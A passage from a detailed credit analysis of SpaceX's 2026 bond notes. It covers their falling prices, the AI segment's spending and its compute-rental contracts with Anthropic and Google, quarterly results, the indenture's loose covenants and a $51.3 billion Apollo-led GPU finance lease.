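Lenders still seemed willing to buy in early July. MUFG found on 8 July that large technology deals were attracting more orders than they needed and that spreads were close to the market average. Its list of the biggest sales since the start of 2025 includes a further sale, of $25 billion, in July.

By early August, investors were warier of technology debt. In the first half of the year, hyperscalers' bond sales had drawn orders for 3.5 to 4.5 times the amount on offer, but the first surprise deal of the second half drew only 1.4 times, Jackson and Liu report. Technology companies, which had long paid less to borrow than the average investment-grade company, now paid more. Jackson and Liu did not expect a credit crisis, because the hyperscalers' finances remained among the strongest in the market, but they thought the supply of AI debt would keep technology spreads from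 falling far.

They also describe an index rule that may have made SpaceX's notes harder to sell. The main Bloomberg index of American corporate bonds excludes "144A-for-life" bonds, which a company sells under Rule 144A and never registers with the SEC. SpaceX sold its notes under that rule, so unless it later registers them, funds that copy the index don't need to buy them. A broader Bloomberg index does include such bonds.

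On 13 August, all five parts of the June notes were trading below face value, according to FXStreet's *Why SpaceX bonds disagree with the stock* (2026). The last column shows buyers' loss if they paid face value in June.

| Notes due | Coupon | Price per $100 | Yield | Rise in yield since June (percentage points) | Fall in market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5.350% | $98.31 | 5.74% | 0.39 | $118 million |
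| 2033 | 5.650% | $96.84 | 6.21% | 0.56 | $190 million |
| 2036 | 5.875% | $94.73 | 6.60% | 0.73 | $316 million |
| 2046 | 6.600% | $90.70 | 7.50% | 0.90 | $233 million |
| 2056 | 6.650% | $89.44 | 7.54% | 0.89 | $370 million |

The notes had lost about $1.2 billion of market value, or 4.9%. The $400 million loss in June excluded the effect of Treasury yields, so the two figures are not comparable. The yield on the 2056 notes had risen by about 90 basis points. FXStreet describes the notes as that much "wider", but some of the rise may have come from higher yields on government bonds.

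The five-year notes, whose yield rose 0.39 points, give a rough idea of how much. If Treasury yields rose equally at every maturity and SpaceX's five-year spread didn't narrow, Treasuries explain at most 0.39 points of the rise on the 2056 notes. The remaining 50 basis points or more would come from a wider spread, up from 175 basis points to at least 225. Treasury yields rarely move so evenly, and if long-term yields rose faster, the spread would have widened less. Still, SpaceX's long spreads probably kept widening after June.

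The shares moved differently, falling to about $105 early in August, well below the $135 listing price, before recovering to $146 by the 13th. SpaceX nearly broke even on its operations in the second quarter, losing $143 million compared with $970 million a year earlier. That helped both shareholders and lenders, but its capital spending reached $28.5 billion in six months, four times as much as in the first half of 2025. Shareholders could hope for a large return on that spending, but it left SpaceX with less cash to repay its lenders.

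SpaceX borrowed at a good time. At the yields of 13 August, the same $25 billion would have cost about $1.62 billion a year, almost $160 million more than SpaceX had agreed to pay in June. By October, the most expensive part of its new private borrowing cost as much as 8.75%, compared with 6.65% for the most expensive June notes, according to Hoffman (2026), *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*.

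## Whether the AI spending can pay for itself

Starlink's profits cover the interest on the June notes, but SpaceX also has to repay $25 billion, and it is spending far more than that on AI. Optimistic lenders expected the AI business to start covering its own costs while SpaceX still had plenty of cash. Sceptics doubted this, or wanted a higher return for taking the risk. The accounts available in June supported the sceptics' view. Since then, AI revenue and AI spending have both grown faster than analysts forecast.

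### The AI segment before the bond sale

In 2025 the AI segment lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, so it spent about $3 for every $1 it brought in. That loss excludes most of the segment's $12.7 billion of capital spending, a figure the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz took from the prospectus. Starlink and the launch business together spent $8 billion. Without the AI investment, SpaceX's cash deficit for the year would have been about $1.4 billion instead of $14.1 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment's capital spending was $7.7 billion, more than nine times its revenue, out of $10.1 billion for the whole company.

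Lenders could learn little from these figures about the business SpaceX was moving into. Advertising on X supplied $343 million of the AI segment's $818 million in first-quarter revenue, and advertising revenue over the first half of the year was 18% lower than a year earlier, according to the second-quarter results SpaceX (2026) published in August. SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic in May and to Google in June, too late for income from either contract to appear in the accounts lenders could read before the bond sale. They therefore had to judge the business from the contracts themselves.

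### What the money buys

Most of the AI spending goes on data centres and the chips inside them. The main sites are Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, and Colossus II. SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, places Colossus II in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. By the end of June SpaceX owned servers and networking equipment that had cost $34.8 billion, two and a half times the cost of its satellites, according to The Primer Desk (2026), an anonymous research site that works from the company's filings. Another $12.6 billion had gone into assets still under construction, mostly for AI.

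Companies usually describe the size of a data centre by the electricity it can use. SpaceX's installed AI chips could draw 1.4 gigawatts (billion watts) at the end of June, up from 0.4 a year earlier. The AI segment spent about $33 billion over those twelve months, some of it on equipment that was not yet running. Each new gigawatt cost very roughly $20–33 billion, depending on how much of the spending on unfinished work is excluded.

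Management wants up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for AI by the end of 2027, although S&P Global reports that about 15 is more realistic. Filling 15 gigawatts with chips at the same cost would take another $270–450 billion. SpaceX does not have to fill the buildings as soon as they are ready, but the June notes could pay for only a small part of the plan.

The sites also need a reliable power supply. Gas turbines power Colossus II, and the civil rights organisation NAACP has asked a court to stop their use under the Clean Air Act. The US government has moved to intervene and have the case dismissed. If the NAACP won, SpaceX might be unable to run the site's expensive chips at full capacity.

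SpaceX uses some of its computing power to train and run Grok and rents out the rest. Its prospectus described the Anthropic deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Cory Johnson, a market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research who thought the IPO was about "hopes and dreams", also pointed to the spare capacity in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

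The spare capacity could mean that SpaceX built more than Grok needed. A less worrying explanation is that SpaceX was moving its own training to the newer Colossus II, which left the older site free to rent out. Lenders have little reason to care which is true as long as someone pays for the chips.

### The contracts with Anthropic and Google

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the machines into service. The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). In return, Anthropic can use about 325,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the Nvidia chips that do most AI computing. These include all of the more than 220,000 GPUs at the original Colossus site. Anthropic planned to use them mainly to answer requests from Claude subscribers.

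Google signed a computing deal with SpaceX on 5 June, a week before SpaceX's shares began trading. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs and related equipment, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). SpaceX had to deliver the chips by 30 September, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) also reported. If SpaceX was more than a month late, Google could end the deal immediately or accept fewer chips for a lower fee.

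| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Date signed | 3 May 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion from July 2026 | $920 million from October 2026 |
| Last month | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total over the full term | Nearly $45 billion | About $30 billion |
| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Fee per GPU per hour | $5.27 | $11.46 |
| When either side can give 90 days' notice | After the first three months | After 31 December 2026 |

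The hourly fees are calculated as if the customer pays for every hour of the year. Google pays more than twice as much per chip, probably because it gets newer chips. The original Colossus site includes Nvidia's older H100s, which are less powerful.

SpaceX also has a $6.3 billion contract with Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops AI models. That brings the headline value of the three deals to about $82 billion, more than three times the amount SpaceX borrowed in June.

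### How much of the revenue is firm

SpaceX's filings confirm Musk's statement that the Anthropic agreements can be cancelled with 90 days' notice. The passage that Willison (2026) reproduced from the May version of the prospectus gives either party this right and mentions no minimum term. The final version, from June, adds that the right begins after the first three months, which is slightly better for lenders.

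Those terms appear to let Anthropic give notice from early August and leave from early November. SpaceX could therefore count on $5 billion from four months at the full fee, July to October, plus the reduced fees for May and June, which probably came to about $1.5 billion. That makes about $6.5 billion of firm revenue when the two companies signed, or about 14% of the $45 billion.

The firm amount shrank once the initial period ended, because SpaceX could then be sure of only the next 90 days' fees, about $3.7 billion. In December 2026, that was about 10% of the $37.5 billion due over the contract's remaining 30 months.

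Google cannot give notice until the start of 2027, so it is committed until about the end of March. If SpaceX delivered the chips on time, it is guaranteed six months of the full fee, or $5.5 billion, 18% of the headline total.

SpaceX's own accounts support these estimates. In August it reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from its new computing agreements, a term it defines as revenue from the period when neither side can cancel. The estimates for Anthropic and Google add up to $12 billion. Google's reduced fees before October and smaller customers could account for the other $2 billion or so. SpaceX never told investors that the full $75 billion from Anthropic and Google was guaranteed, although many headlines gave that impression.

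The contract may last even though it is easy to cancel. Cape Fear Advisors argues that a deal worth $15 billion a year is too important for either side to change quietly. Anthropic also has good reason to stay while computing power is scarce, because if it left, it would have to find several hundred thousand chips elsewhere within three months or serve its customers more slowly.

If the price of computing power rises, SpaceX can also use the notice period to negotiate a higher fee by threatening to leave, or to take the chips back for Grok. Anthropic and Google can threaten to leave if the price falls, and negotiate a lower fee. Lenders gain little from a higher fee because their interest is fixed, but they could lose a great deal if both customers left during a glut. Other data-centre owners would then be looking for tenants too, and SpaceX would have to accept whatever rent it could get.

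SpaceX's own commitments are much firmer. At the end of June it owed $28.0 billion under contracts it could not cancel, mainly for AI infrastructure and computing capacity from other companies, and $22.2 billion of that falls due in 2027. The Primer Desk considers this mismatch the main weakness of the AI business. SpaceX had enough cash at the end of September to pay those commitments three times over, but the mismatch will become more dangerous if it signs more contracts like these while its cash runs down.

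### Buying Cursor with shares

SpaceX's $60 billion all-stock purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, grew out of a 19 April agreement to develop models together, in which SpaceX supplied GPUs and Cursor supplied staff, data and software. If SpaceX had dropped the purchase, it would have owed $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services.

Paying in shares was better for lenders because the price was more than twice the size of the June notes. Shareholders bore the cost instead. The $60 billion of stock equaled about 4% of the company in early August, when The Primer Desk valued it at $1.44 trillion, and about 3% at October's higher share price.

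Cursor also gives the AI segment income that does not come from renting chips to its competitors. SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor and released the model in July. It expected to complete its purchase of Cursor in the third quarter. Cursor's revenue helps to explain the jump in AI revenue that quarter, so the data centres do not account for all of the increase.

### The forecasts and the 2026 results

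In June, KeyBanc expected SpaceX to have free cash flow of minus $28 billion in 2026. That forecast now looks far too optimistic, because SpaceX ran a cash deficit of $25.0 billion in the first six months, nearly 90% of what KeyBanc expected for the whole year.

The table shows the first three quarters. SpaceX published the figures for the first two, and most of the third-quarter figures come from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The third-quarter cash flow figures are estimates.

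| Billions of dollars | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.69 | 7.81 | 14.6 |
| AI revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Connectivity revenue | 3.26 | 4.29 | 5.25 |
| Operating profit or loss | -1.94 | -0.14 | 2.79 |
| Net profit or loss | -4.28 | -0.54 | 4.4 |
| Cash from operations | 1.05 | 2.42 | About 6 to 10 |
| Capital spending | 10.11 | 18.37 | 19.6 |
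| Free cash flow | -9.06 | -15.95 | About -10 to -14 |

SpaceX's second-quarter revenue was 92% higher than a year earlier. But its capital spending of $18.4 billion was well above the roughly $13 billion analysts had expected, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Peers pointed out in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that the company had burned twice as much cash as it took in revenue. The shares fell 13.6% the next day.

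Musk defended the spending by saying it would bring SpaceX's revenue to $1 trillion a year by 2030, a year earlier than he had previously expected (Fortune, August 2026). At the third-quarter rate, SpaceX's revenue is about $58 billion a year, so it would have to grow seventeenfold in four years. SpaceX needs far less growth than that to repay its lenders, but the target suggests that Musk will keep investing as fast as he can raise the money.

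Third-quarter revenue was $1.7 billion more than analysts had expected, and AI accounted for $1.1 billion of the difference. AI revenue almost tripled in three months and overtook Starlink's. Anthropic paid its full fee for the first time, which would account for about $2.2 billion of the increase in AI revenue from the previous quarter. The other $2.8 billion probably came from Cursor, Google's early payments and other customers.

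The net profit of $4.4 billion overstates how well the business did, because it is $1.6 billion more than the operating profit. The difference must have come from items such as investment gains or tax credits, which lenders cannot count on recurring. Gerut compares the profit with a loss of $5.5 billion a year earlier, but the loss figure is probably wrong, since SpaceX lost only $4.9 billion in the whole of 2025.

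SpaceX's cash balance gives a rough guide to its third-quarter cash flow. It had $100.0 billion of cash and securities at the end of June and, by Fitch's count, $89.9 billion at the end of September, while its debt stayed at about $38 billion. If the company had no other large receipts or payments, it ran a cash deficit of about $10 billion, which means its operations brought in nearly $10 billion.

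That may be too high. With depreciation and share-based pay added back at their second-quarter levels, SpaceX's operations earned only about $6.5 billion. Customers may have paid in advance, or SpaceX may have received equipment it had not yet paid for, in which case the bill will reduce its cash later. But even at the upper end of the range, the deficit was smaller than in the second quarter, because revenue rose by $6.8 billion and capital spending by only $1.2 billion.

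The improvement may not last. In August Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, told investors to expect similar capital spending in each of the next two quarters. That was about right for the third quarter, but SpaceX has since forecast $35–40 billion for the fourth, roughly double what Johnsen had indicated. That would bring the total for 2026 to $83–88 billion. Before the second-quarter results, analysts had expected $48.7 billion for the year, according to another August article in Fortune (2026). SpaceX had already spent almost that much by the end of September.

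If SpaceX pays for all of this in cash and operations bring in $12 billion in the fourth quarter, its free cash flow deficit for 2026 will be about $58 billion to $67 billion, more than twice what KeyBanc forecast. The reported deficit may be smaller if SpaceX leases some of the chips, because it would then pay for them over several years.

S&P's forecast that SpaceX would spend more cash than it brought in until 2030 has held up better. Analysts now expect capital spending of $197.4 billion in 2028, according to figures that Melissa Otto of S&P Global's research business gave Gerut. To cover that from its operations, SpaceX would have to generate five to eight times as much cash from them as it did at the third-quarter rate.

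### Whether the AI segment covers its costs

A company can run a cash deficit even when its investments are profitable. If it builds a profitable data centre every year, each larger than the last, the deficit can last for as long as the company keeps growing. A better test is whether the equipment already in use earns more than it costs, including depreciation and interest on the money borrowed to buy it.

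The AI segment failed that test in the second quarter. It earned $1.15 billion before depreciation and share-based pay, up from a loss of $0.61 billion in the first quarter. But depreciation was $1.89 billion, and the segment had an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

The AI segment probably came close to breaking even or made a small profit in the third quarter. SpaceX's operating profit was $2.79 billion and Connectivity's was $2.37 billion, which leaves $0.42 billion for the AI and Space segments together. Space had revenue of $1.77 billion, so if its costs were the same as in the second quarter, it made about $0.27 billion and AI made the remaining $0.15 billion. If Starship development pushed up Space's costs, the AI profit was larger.

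The AI segment's quarterly operating profit of $150 million was a rapid improvement from a loss of $2.47 billion two quarters earlier. But the segment invested about $36 billion from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026. Borrowing that much at the average rate on the June notes would cost $530 million a quarter, so by that standard the profit is not yet enough to cover the cost of capital.

The rental business is probably doing better than the AI segment as a whole. The segment spent $2.18 billion on research and development in the second quarter, largely on computing for its own models, and it also includes X. Anthropic and Google may well be paying more than their share of the data centres' costs, with the surplus going to Grok. SpaceX does not publish separate profits for the rental business and Grok. If the rental business is profitable, lenders have some protection, because SpaceX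 could spend less on Grok and still collect the rent.

The result also depends on how long the chips remain useful. SpaceX owned $34.8 billion of servers and networking equipment in June, which costs $7.0 billion a year if spread over five years. If customers will pay good prices for only three years, the cost rises to $11.6 billion a year. The increase is more than $1 billion a quarter, enough to turn a small AI profit back into a loss.

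Anthropic's and Google's contracts both end in about three years, even if neither customer leaves early. SpaceX will then have to rent out chips that are three years older, in competition with newer ones. The first of the June notes fall due about two years after that, in July 2031.

### If Anthropic left

SpaceX's revenue increasingly depends on a few customers. Two unnamed customers each supplied more than a tenth of its second-quarter revenue. "Customer A" accounted for 18.3% and bought from all three segments, so The Primer Desk thinks it is probably the US government. "Customer B" accounted for 19.5%, or $1.5 billion, all of it in the AI segment. Customer B is almost certainly Anthropic, since SpaceX's new computing agreements brought in $1.6 billion in total that quarter.

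Anthropic's full fee of $3.75 billion a quarter would have made up about 26% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue and half of the AI segment's. Google's full fee adds $2.76 billion a quarter from October. In August, analysts expected SpaceX's 2026 revenue to be $45.9 billion, which would require $18.8 billion in the fourth quarter. The two fees would make up about 35% of that fourth-quarter revenue.

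If Anthropic had left before the third quarter and SpaceX had found no other tenant, the operating profit of $2.79 billion would have become a loss of almost $1 billion. Depreciation continues whether or not anyone uses the chips, and SpaceX would save only some electricity and running costs. It would probably find new tenants for many of the chips, but perhaps at lower prices.

The June notes would still be safe for some time. Connectivity's operating profit of $2.37 billion was more than six times the quarterly interest on them and had nearly doubled in a year, even though Starlink added 1.6 million subscribers in the quarter, fewer than the 2.29 million analysts had expected. But SpaceX would find it much harder to keep investing $20 billion or more a quarter, and its non-cancellable commitments would limit how quickly it could cut back.

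John Lloyd of Janus Henderson expected the spending to bring returns "pretty quickly", and the AI business did go from a large loss to roughly breaking even within six months of the Anthropic deal. Sceptics were right that SpaceX would spend its cash much faster than the forecasts implied, and about half of the AI segment's revenue comes from a customer that can leave in three months. The sceptics' point matters more to lenders for now, because SpaceX is spending the new income, and much of its savings, on further expansion before the existing data centres have earned back their cost.

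Fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027, will be the first to include Google's full fee. By then Google will have the right to give notice.

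## Whether further borrowing weakens the first bondholders

SpaceX did not expect to sell more shares, so buyers of the June notes knew that new debt would probably pay for much of the AI expansion. On 1 December 2026 the company signed a lease for up to $51.3 billion of AI chips and related equipment, about twice the size of the June notes and at a much higher interest rate. The terms of the notes allowed this. The lease will hurt noteholders if the chips earn less than they cost, because the investors financing the chips have a stronger claim on them and should get most of their money back before the first notes fall due.

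### How new debt can hurt existing lenders

A company pays all its lenders from the same cash. If it borrows to buy something that earns less than the new interest and repayments, it has less cash to pay its older debts, and other investors may be less willing to refinance them.

New debt can also reduce what older lenders recover in a bankruptcy. A lender with collateral gets the value of that collateral first. Unsecured lenders, such as the June noteholders, share what remains in proportion to their claims. Suppose a company owes $40 billion of unsecured debt, goes bankrupt, and its businesses sell for $30 billion. The table shows what happens if it had also borrowed $20 billion to buy equipment that now sells for only $10 billion.

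| New borrowing | Old lenders recover | New lenders recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – |
| $20 billion, unsecured | 67% | 67% |
| $20 billion, with a claim on the equipment and on the company for any shortfall | 60% | 80% |
| $20 billion, with a claim on the equipment only | 75% | 50% |

Old lenders do worst when new lenders can take the equipment and also claim the $10 billion shortfall from the rest of the company. If the equipment had kept its $20 billion value, that arrangement would have cost them nothing.

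The effect on noteholders also depends on which company in the group borrows. SpaceX itself owes the June notes, and its subsidiaries are not parties to the agreement. If a subsidiary such as xAI takes out a loan, its lenders have first claim on that subsidiary's assets, even without collateral, and noteholders can reach only what is left.

### How much debt lenders expected

In June, S&P forecast that SpaceX's adjusted debt would reach $132 billion in 2028. Analysts at the investment bank Oppenheimer expected SpaceX's debt minus cash to exceed $400 billion by 2031, the year the first notes fall due. SpaceX had $72 billion more cash than debt in June, so Oppenheimer's forecast implies that debt minus cash will rise by more than $470 billion in about five years.

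At the average rate on the June notes, SpaceX would pay about $7.7 billion a year in interest on S&P's debt figure and $23 billion on Oppenheimer's. SpaceX's third-quarter 2026 revenue was equivalent to $58 billion a year, so the company could comfortably carry the larger debt only if the borrowed money produced a great deal of new income.

S&P's debt forecast left out SpaceX's plans to make its own chips. SpaceX's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), still mentions Terafab, the chip-factory project, among the company's growth plans. If SpaceX borrows to build a large chip factory, its debt could easily exceed that forecast.

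Mark Dowding of RBC BlueBay believed that investors sold the notes in June because they expected SpaceX to borrow more. If they expected it to offer more bonds at higher yields within months, it made sense to sell and buy later, even if they did not think it would default.

### What the June notes allow

A bond's contract is called an indenture, and its restrictions on the borrower are called covenants. The indenture SpaceX signed on 26 June has very few covenants. It sets no limit on total debt or leverage and restricts only debt secured on "Principal Property". If SpaceX borrows against such property, it must normally give the noteholders an equal claim on it.

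Principal Property covers factories, test plants, spaceports, research facilities and similar sites in the United States. The definition does not list data centres, satellites, radio spectrum or customer contracts. It excludes the main campuses at Starbase in Texas and Hawthorne in California, any site worth less than 2% of SpaceX's total assets, and any site the board decides in good faith is not important to the business.

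| What SpaceX might do | What the indenture requires |
|---|---|
| Sell more unsecured bonds | Nothing |
| Lease AI chips or borrow against them | Probably nothing |
| Pledge satellites, spectrum or customer contracts | Apparently nothing |
| Mortgage an important factory or spaceport | An equal claim for noteholders, unless an exception applies |
| Merge with another company | The surviving company must take on the notes, and SpaceX must not be in default |

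The exceptions are broad. SpaceX can pledge any property as security for a loan to buy or build it, and can arrange the loan up to 24 months after the work is finished. It can also take on other secured debt worth up to 7.5% of its total assets. Noteholders might argue that a data centre where SpaceX trains AI models is a research facility, but the exception for new purchases would still allow SpaceX to finance the chips with secured debt.

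The bridge loan protected lenders better by capping SpaceX's debt and barring it from moving Starlink out of the group. The indenture restricts a transfer only if it covers "all or substantially all" of SpaceX's assets. Starlink probably would not qualify, since it brought in just over a third of third-quarter revenue. SpaceX could therefore transfer Starlink, the business noteholders trust most, and make its assets even harder for them to claim.

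The indenture also has no cross-default clause, which would let noteholders demand repayment if SpaceX defaulted on another debt. They can act if SpaceX is 30 days late with interest, fails to repay principal, enters bankruptcy, or doesn't fix a covenant breach within 90 days of a formal notice. If SpaceX stopped paying for its chips but kept paying interest on the notes, the chip investors could negotiate with it while the noteholders waited.

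Loose terms like these are common in investment-grade bonds. Buyers rely instead on the borrower's financial strength and its wish to keep a good rating, while lenders to junk-rated companies usually insist on tighter limits. The terms suit SpaceX less well than a company with steady profits and modest plans, because SpaceX's financial strength in June was largely cash that it intended to spend.

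Noteholders did get some protection on other points. SpaceX can repay the notes early, but until shortly before they fall due it must pay at least their face value, and more if Treasury yields have dropped far enough. It also agreed to try to exchange them for registered notes within 540 days, or by mid-December 2027. Registration would not limit new debt, but it would make the notes easier to sell and should remove one obstacle to including them in the main bond indexes.

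### The chip lease

DiMauro and Hoffman reported that by 22 October, SpaceX's plan to borrow $40 billion for chips and data centres was becoming more expensive as investors worried about AI. Two days later SpaceX signed a binding commitment letter, a promise to complete the deal on agreed terms. Miller (2026) describes the deal in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* as a master finance lease led by the investment firm Apollo and Goldman Sachs. A master lease sets the general terms, and each delivery of chips gets its own payment schedule.

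An entity managed by an Apollo affiliate buys Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which are due to reach SpaceX in 2027, and leases them to SpaceX in batches. Reuters reported in *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026) that each lease would run for a little over five years from the day the equipment arrived.

To raise the money, the Apollo entity priced about $44 billion of senior and subordinated notes on 20 November, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). If the rent falls short, subordinated noteholders lose money before senior noteholders. BlackRock, Goldman Sachs's asset management arm and accounts advised by KKR promised to buy large amounts. Demand was strong enough for the banks to enlarge the deal.

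SpaceX signed the lease on 1 December on different terms from those in October's letter, according to Second Order by TKN's *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (2026). SpaceX must now pay 15% of the cost of each batch before the Apollo entity buys it. If SpaceX takes all the equipment, it will pay about $7.7 billion this way and the entity will finance the other $43.6 billion. Under the letter, SpaceX would have paid nothing upfront, and the principal, the amount it would repay before interest, was about $40 billion.

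Once SpaceX has made every payment on a batch of chips, it can take ownership for a token price, according to Second Order by TKN. Until then the Apollo entity is the legal owner, but the arrangement works much like a loan to buy the chips. American courts usually treat a lease with such a purchase option as a secured loan, whatever the parties call it.

SpaceX can end a lease early by paying the outstanding balance plus a "make-whole" amount, which compensates investors for interest they would have earned. Second Order by TKN reports that the lease also contains customary events of default. After a default under this kind of agreement, the owner can usually repossess and sell the equipment, then claim any shortfall from the customer. If those terms apply here, the Apollo entity would have the kind of double claim that hurts unsecured lenders most.

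### One $1 billion batch

According to Miller, October's letter set the rent at 5% of each batch's financed cost plus a fixed annual rate on the outstanding balance. *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (secwatch.observer, 2026) shows that the 5% is due every quarter, so SpaceX would have repaid each batch in 20 quarters, or five years. Under the signed lease, SpaceX pays one-nineteenth of the financed cost each quarter, plus interest at an average rate of about 8.28%.

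The table applies both sets of terms to equipment that costs $1 billion. Both columns use an interest rate of 8.28% because October's letter did not specify one. For simplicity, both also place SpaceX's payments at the end of each quarter, although the October terms required payment in advance.

| Millions of dollars | October terms | Signed lease |
|---|---|---|
| Payment before purchase | 0 | 150 |
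| Amount financed | 1,000 | 850 |
| Principal repaid each quarter | 50.0 | 44.7 |
| Interest in the first quarter | 20.7 | 17.6 |
| First quarterly payment | 70.7 | 62.3 |
| Last quarterly payment | 51.0 | 45.7 |
| Total interest | 217 | 176 |
| Total cost to SpaceX | 1,217 | 1,176 |

The signed lease costs SpaceX less interest because it borrows less. It protects the chip investors better, since SpaceX has already paid for 15% of each batch before they put in any money. They are fully covered as long as the chips keep more value than the balance SpaceX still owes. That depends on how quickly the chips go out of date:

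| Time since delivery | Balance owed on $1 billion of equipment | Value if worthless after five years | Value if worthless after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $671 million | $800 million | $667 million |
| Two years | $492 million | $600 million | $333 million |
| Three years | $313 million | $400 million | $0 |

The two right-hand columns assume that the chips lose value at a steady rate. If the chips last five years, the Apollo entity could sell them at any point and recover its money, and its claim would not reduce what other lenders recover. If they last only three, it would fall short by $159 million after two years and $313 million after three.

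If those shortfalls applied to all $51.3 billion of equipment, they would total about $8 billion and $16 billion. A $16 billion claim would be almost two thirds the size of the June notes. The shortfall could be larger if SpaceX defaulted during a slump in AI, when buyers for so many chips at once would be hard to find.

For now the risk is small compared with SpaceX's value. The company had about 13.6 billion shares in mid-October, according to its third-quarter filing. At the 28 October price of $144, those shares were worth almost $2 trillion. The financed part of the lease is little more than 2% of that.

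### The claim on SpaceX's cash

Second Order by TKN estimates that SpaceX will owe about $3.2 billion a quarter in lease payments once every batch is running, made up of $2.3 billion of principal and, at first, $0.9 billion of interest. Interest on the June notes is less than $0.4 billion a quarter. The lease payments would have used between a third and a half of the cash that SpaceX's operations probably generated in the third quarter, and they do not cover electricity, buildings or staff.

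Anthropic's fee of $3.75 billion a quarter would cover the lease payments, but it is for the use of older chips that SpaceX already owns, and Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice. Miller reports that the new chips are meant to run Grok and expand SpaceX's data centres. Some may serve outside customers, but rent is due on each batch once its lease schedule starts, whether or not anyone uses the chips.

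SpaceX also needs data centres with enough power to run the new chips. At the end of September its installed AI chips could draw 1.7 gigawatts, up from 0.6 a year earlier. The company has not named the data centres that will house the new equipment. If the chips arrive before a site has enough power, SpaceX will have to pay for equipment that earns nothing. The rent starts later if Nvidia delivers the chips late, so a delay at Nvidia would harm lenders less than a delay at SpaceX's own sites.

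The lease could eliminate the surplus of cash and securities over debt that reassured lenders in June. By the end of September, that surplus had already shrunk to about $52 billion, with debt at $38.0 billion. The new equipment costs about the same amount as the surplus, so once all of it arrives, SpaceX's debts will roughly equal its cash and securities, even if the company runs no other cash deficit. SpaceX expects to invest another $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter alone, and its debts will probably exceed its cash and securities by the middle of 2027.

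The effect may be hard to see in SpaceX's accounts at first. The $38.0 billion did not include the financed chips because SpaceX had not received them. A lease that ends with a purchase at a nominal price would normally appear on the balance sheet as debt when the equipment arrives, but SpaceX has not yet said how it will record this one. American accounting rules usually exclude equipment acquired this way from capital spending and count repayments of principal as debt repayments. SpaceX's reported free cash flow for 2027 could therefore improve even though it is spending just as much on chips.

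If SpaceX takes all the equipment and its other debt does not change, it will owe about $82 billion, of which the June notes will make up 31%. Most of the rest will probably be backed by chips and other equipment, because the older debt outside the notes also came largely from equipment deals.

Noteholders will be better off than this suggests by the time their notes come due, because the lease principal falls every quarter while SpaceX repays nothing on the notes until July 2031. If all the leases start in the first half of 2027, SpaceX will have repaid roughly 85–95% of the lease principal by then, leaving between $2 billion and $7 billion. Investors in notes due in 2036 or later may never compete with these leases for repayment. The danger to them is that SpaceX replaces each lease with a larger one, as it would have to if it kept expanding on borrowed money.

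Buyers of the 2031 notes expected SpaceX's cash to protect them, but the lease would take a large share of that cash before they are repaid. SpaceX would have to pay about $53 billion over the life of the lease, about $9 billion of it interest and the rest principal. Most of that would be paid before SpaceX repays the $7 billion it owes the noteholders.

### Why the lease cost more than the notes

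The top rate was 8.75% on the chip financing and 6.65% on the June notes. Hoffman, writing for the news site Semafor, attributed the gap to investors' fears about AI.

Hoffman compares the lease rate with the 6.65% SpaceX pays on its 30-year notes, but a dollar borrowed under the lease stays outstanding for only two and a half years on average. Investors normally accept a lower rate on shorter loans, and a claim on the chips should reduce it further. The average lease rate of 8.28% is almost three percentage points above the 5.35% on SpaceX's five-year notes, so by this measure Hoffman's comparison understates how much more SpaceX paid on the lease.

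But fear of AI losses may not explain all of that difference. The June notes trade in a large market, while investors in a private deal may have to hold it to maturity and usually want a higher return for that. They also committed months before the chips were due, and $44 billion is a lot to raise at once. Some investors hold subordinated notes that take losses first. Market yields had also risen, with the 2031 notes already yielding 5.74% in August, but SpaceX still paid about two and a half percentage points more than that.

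SpaceX may have had good reasons to pay it. If it had issued another $40 billion of ordinary bonds, it would have had to sell them to the same investors who had lost money on the first $25 billion, and prices might have fallen further. The lease brought in private investors instead. Dowding was right that SpaceX would soon take on much more debt, but the lease spared noteholders some of the extra supply that he thought they feared. In return, they have to accept that someone else has the first claim on the chips.

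Musk took the deal as a sign of strength, because SpaceX could borrow when most AI companies could not. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives his view some support. It reports that the AI hardware loans completed in 2026 relied on a company with an established balance sheet, and that several other projects were still waiting for a guarantee, a licence or new shareholders. SpaceX's lease relied on its own credit.

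| Borrower | What lenders relied on | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | A contract with Meta | 7% |
| SpaceX | SpaceX's own credit, plus 15% paid upfront | 8.28% |
| Fermi, which is developing a power and data-centre site | Turbines and other equipment | 12.3–16.9% |

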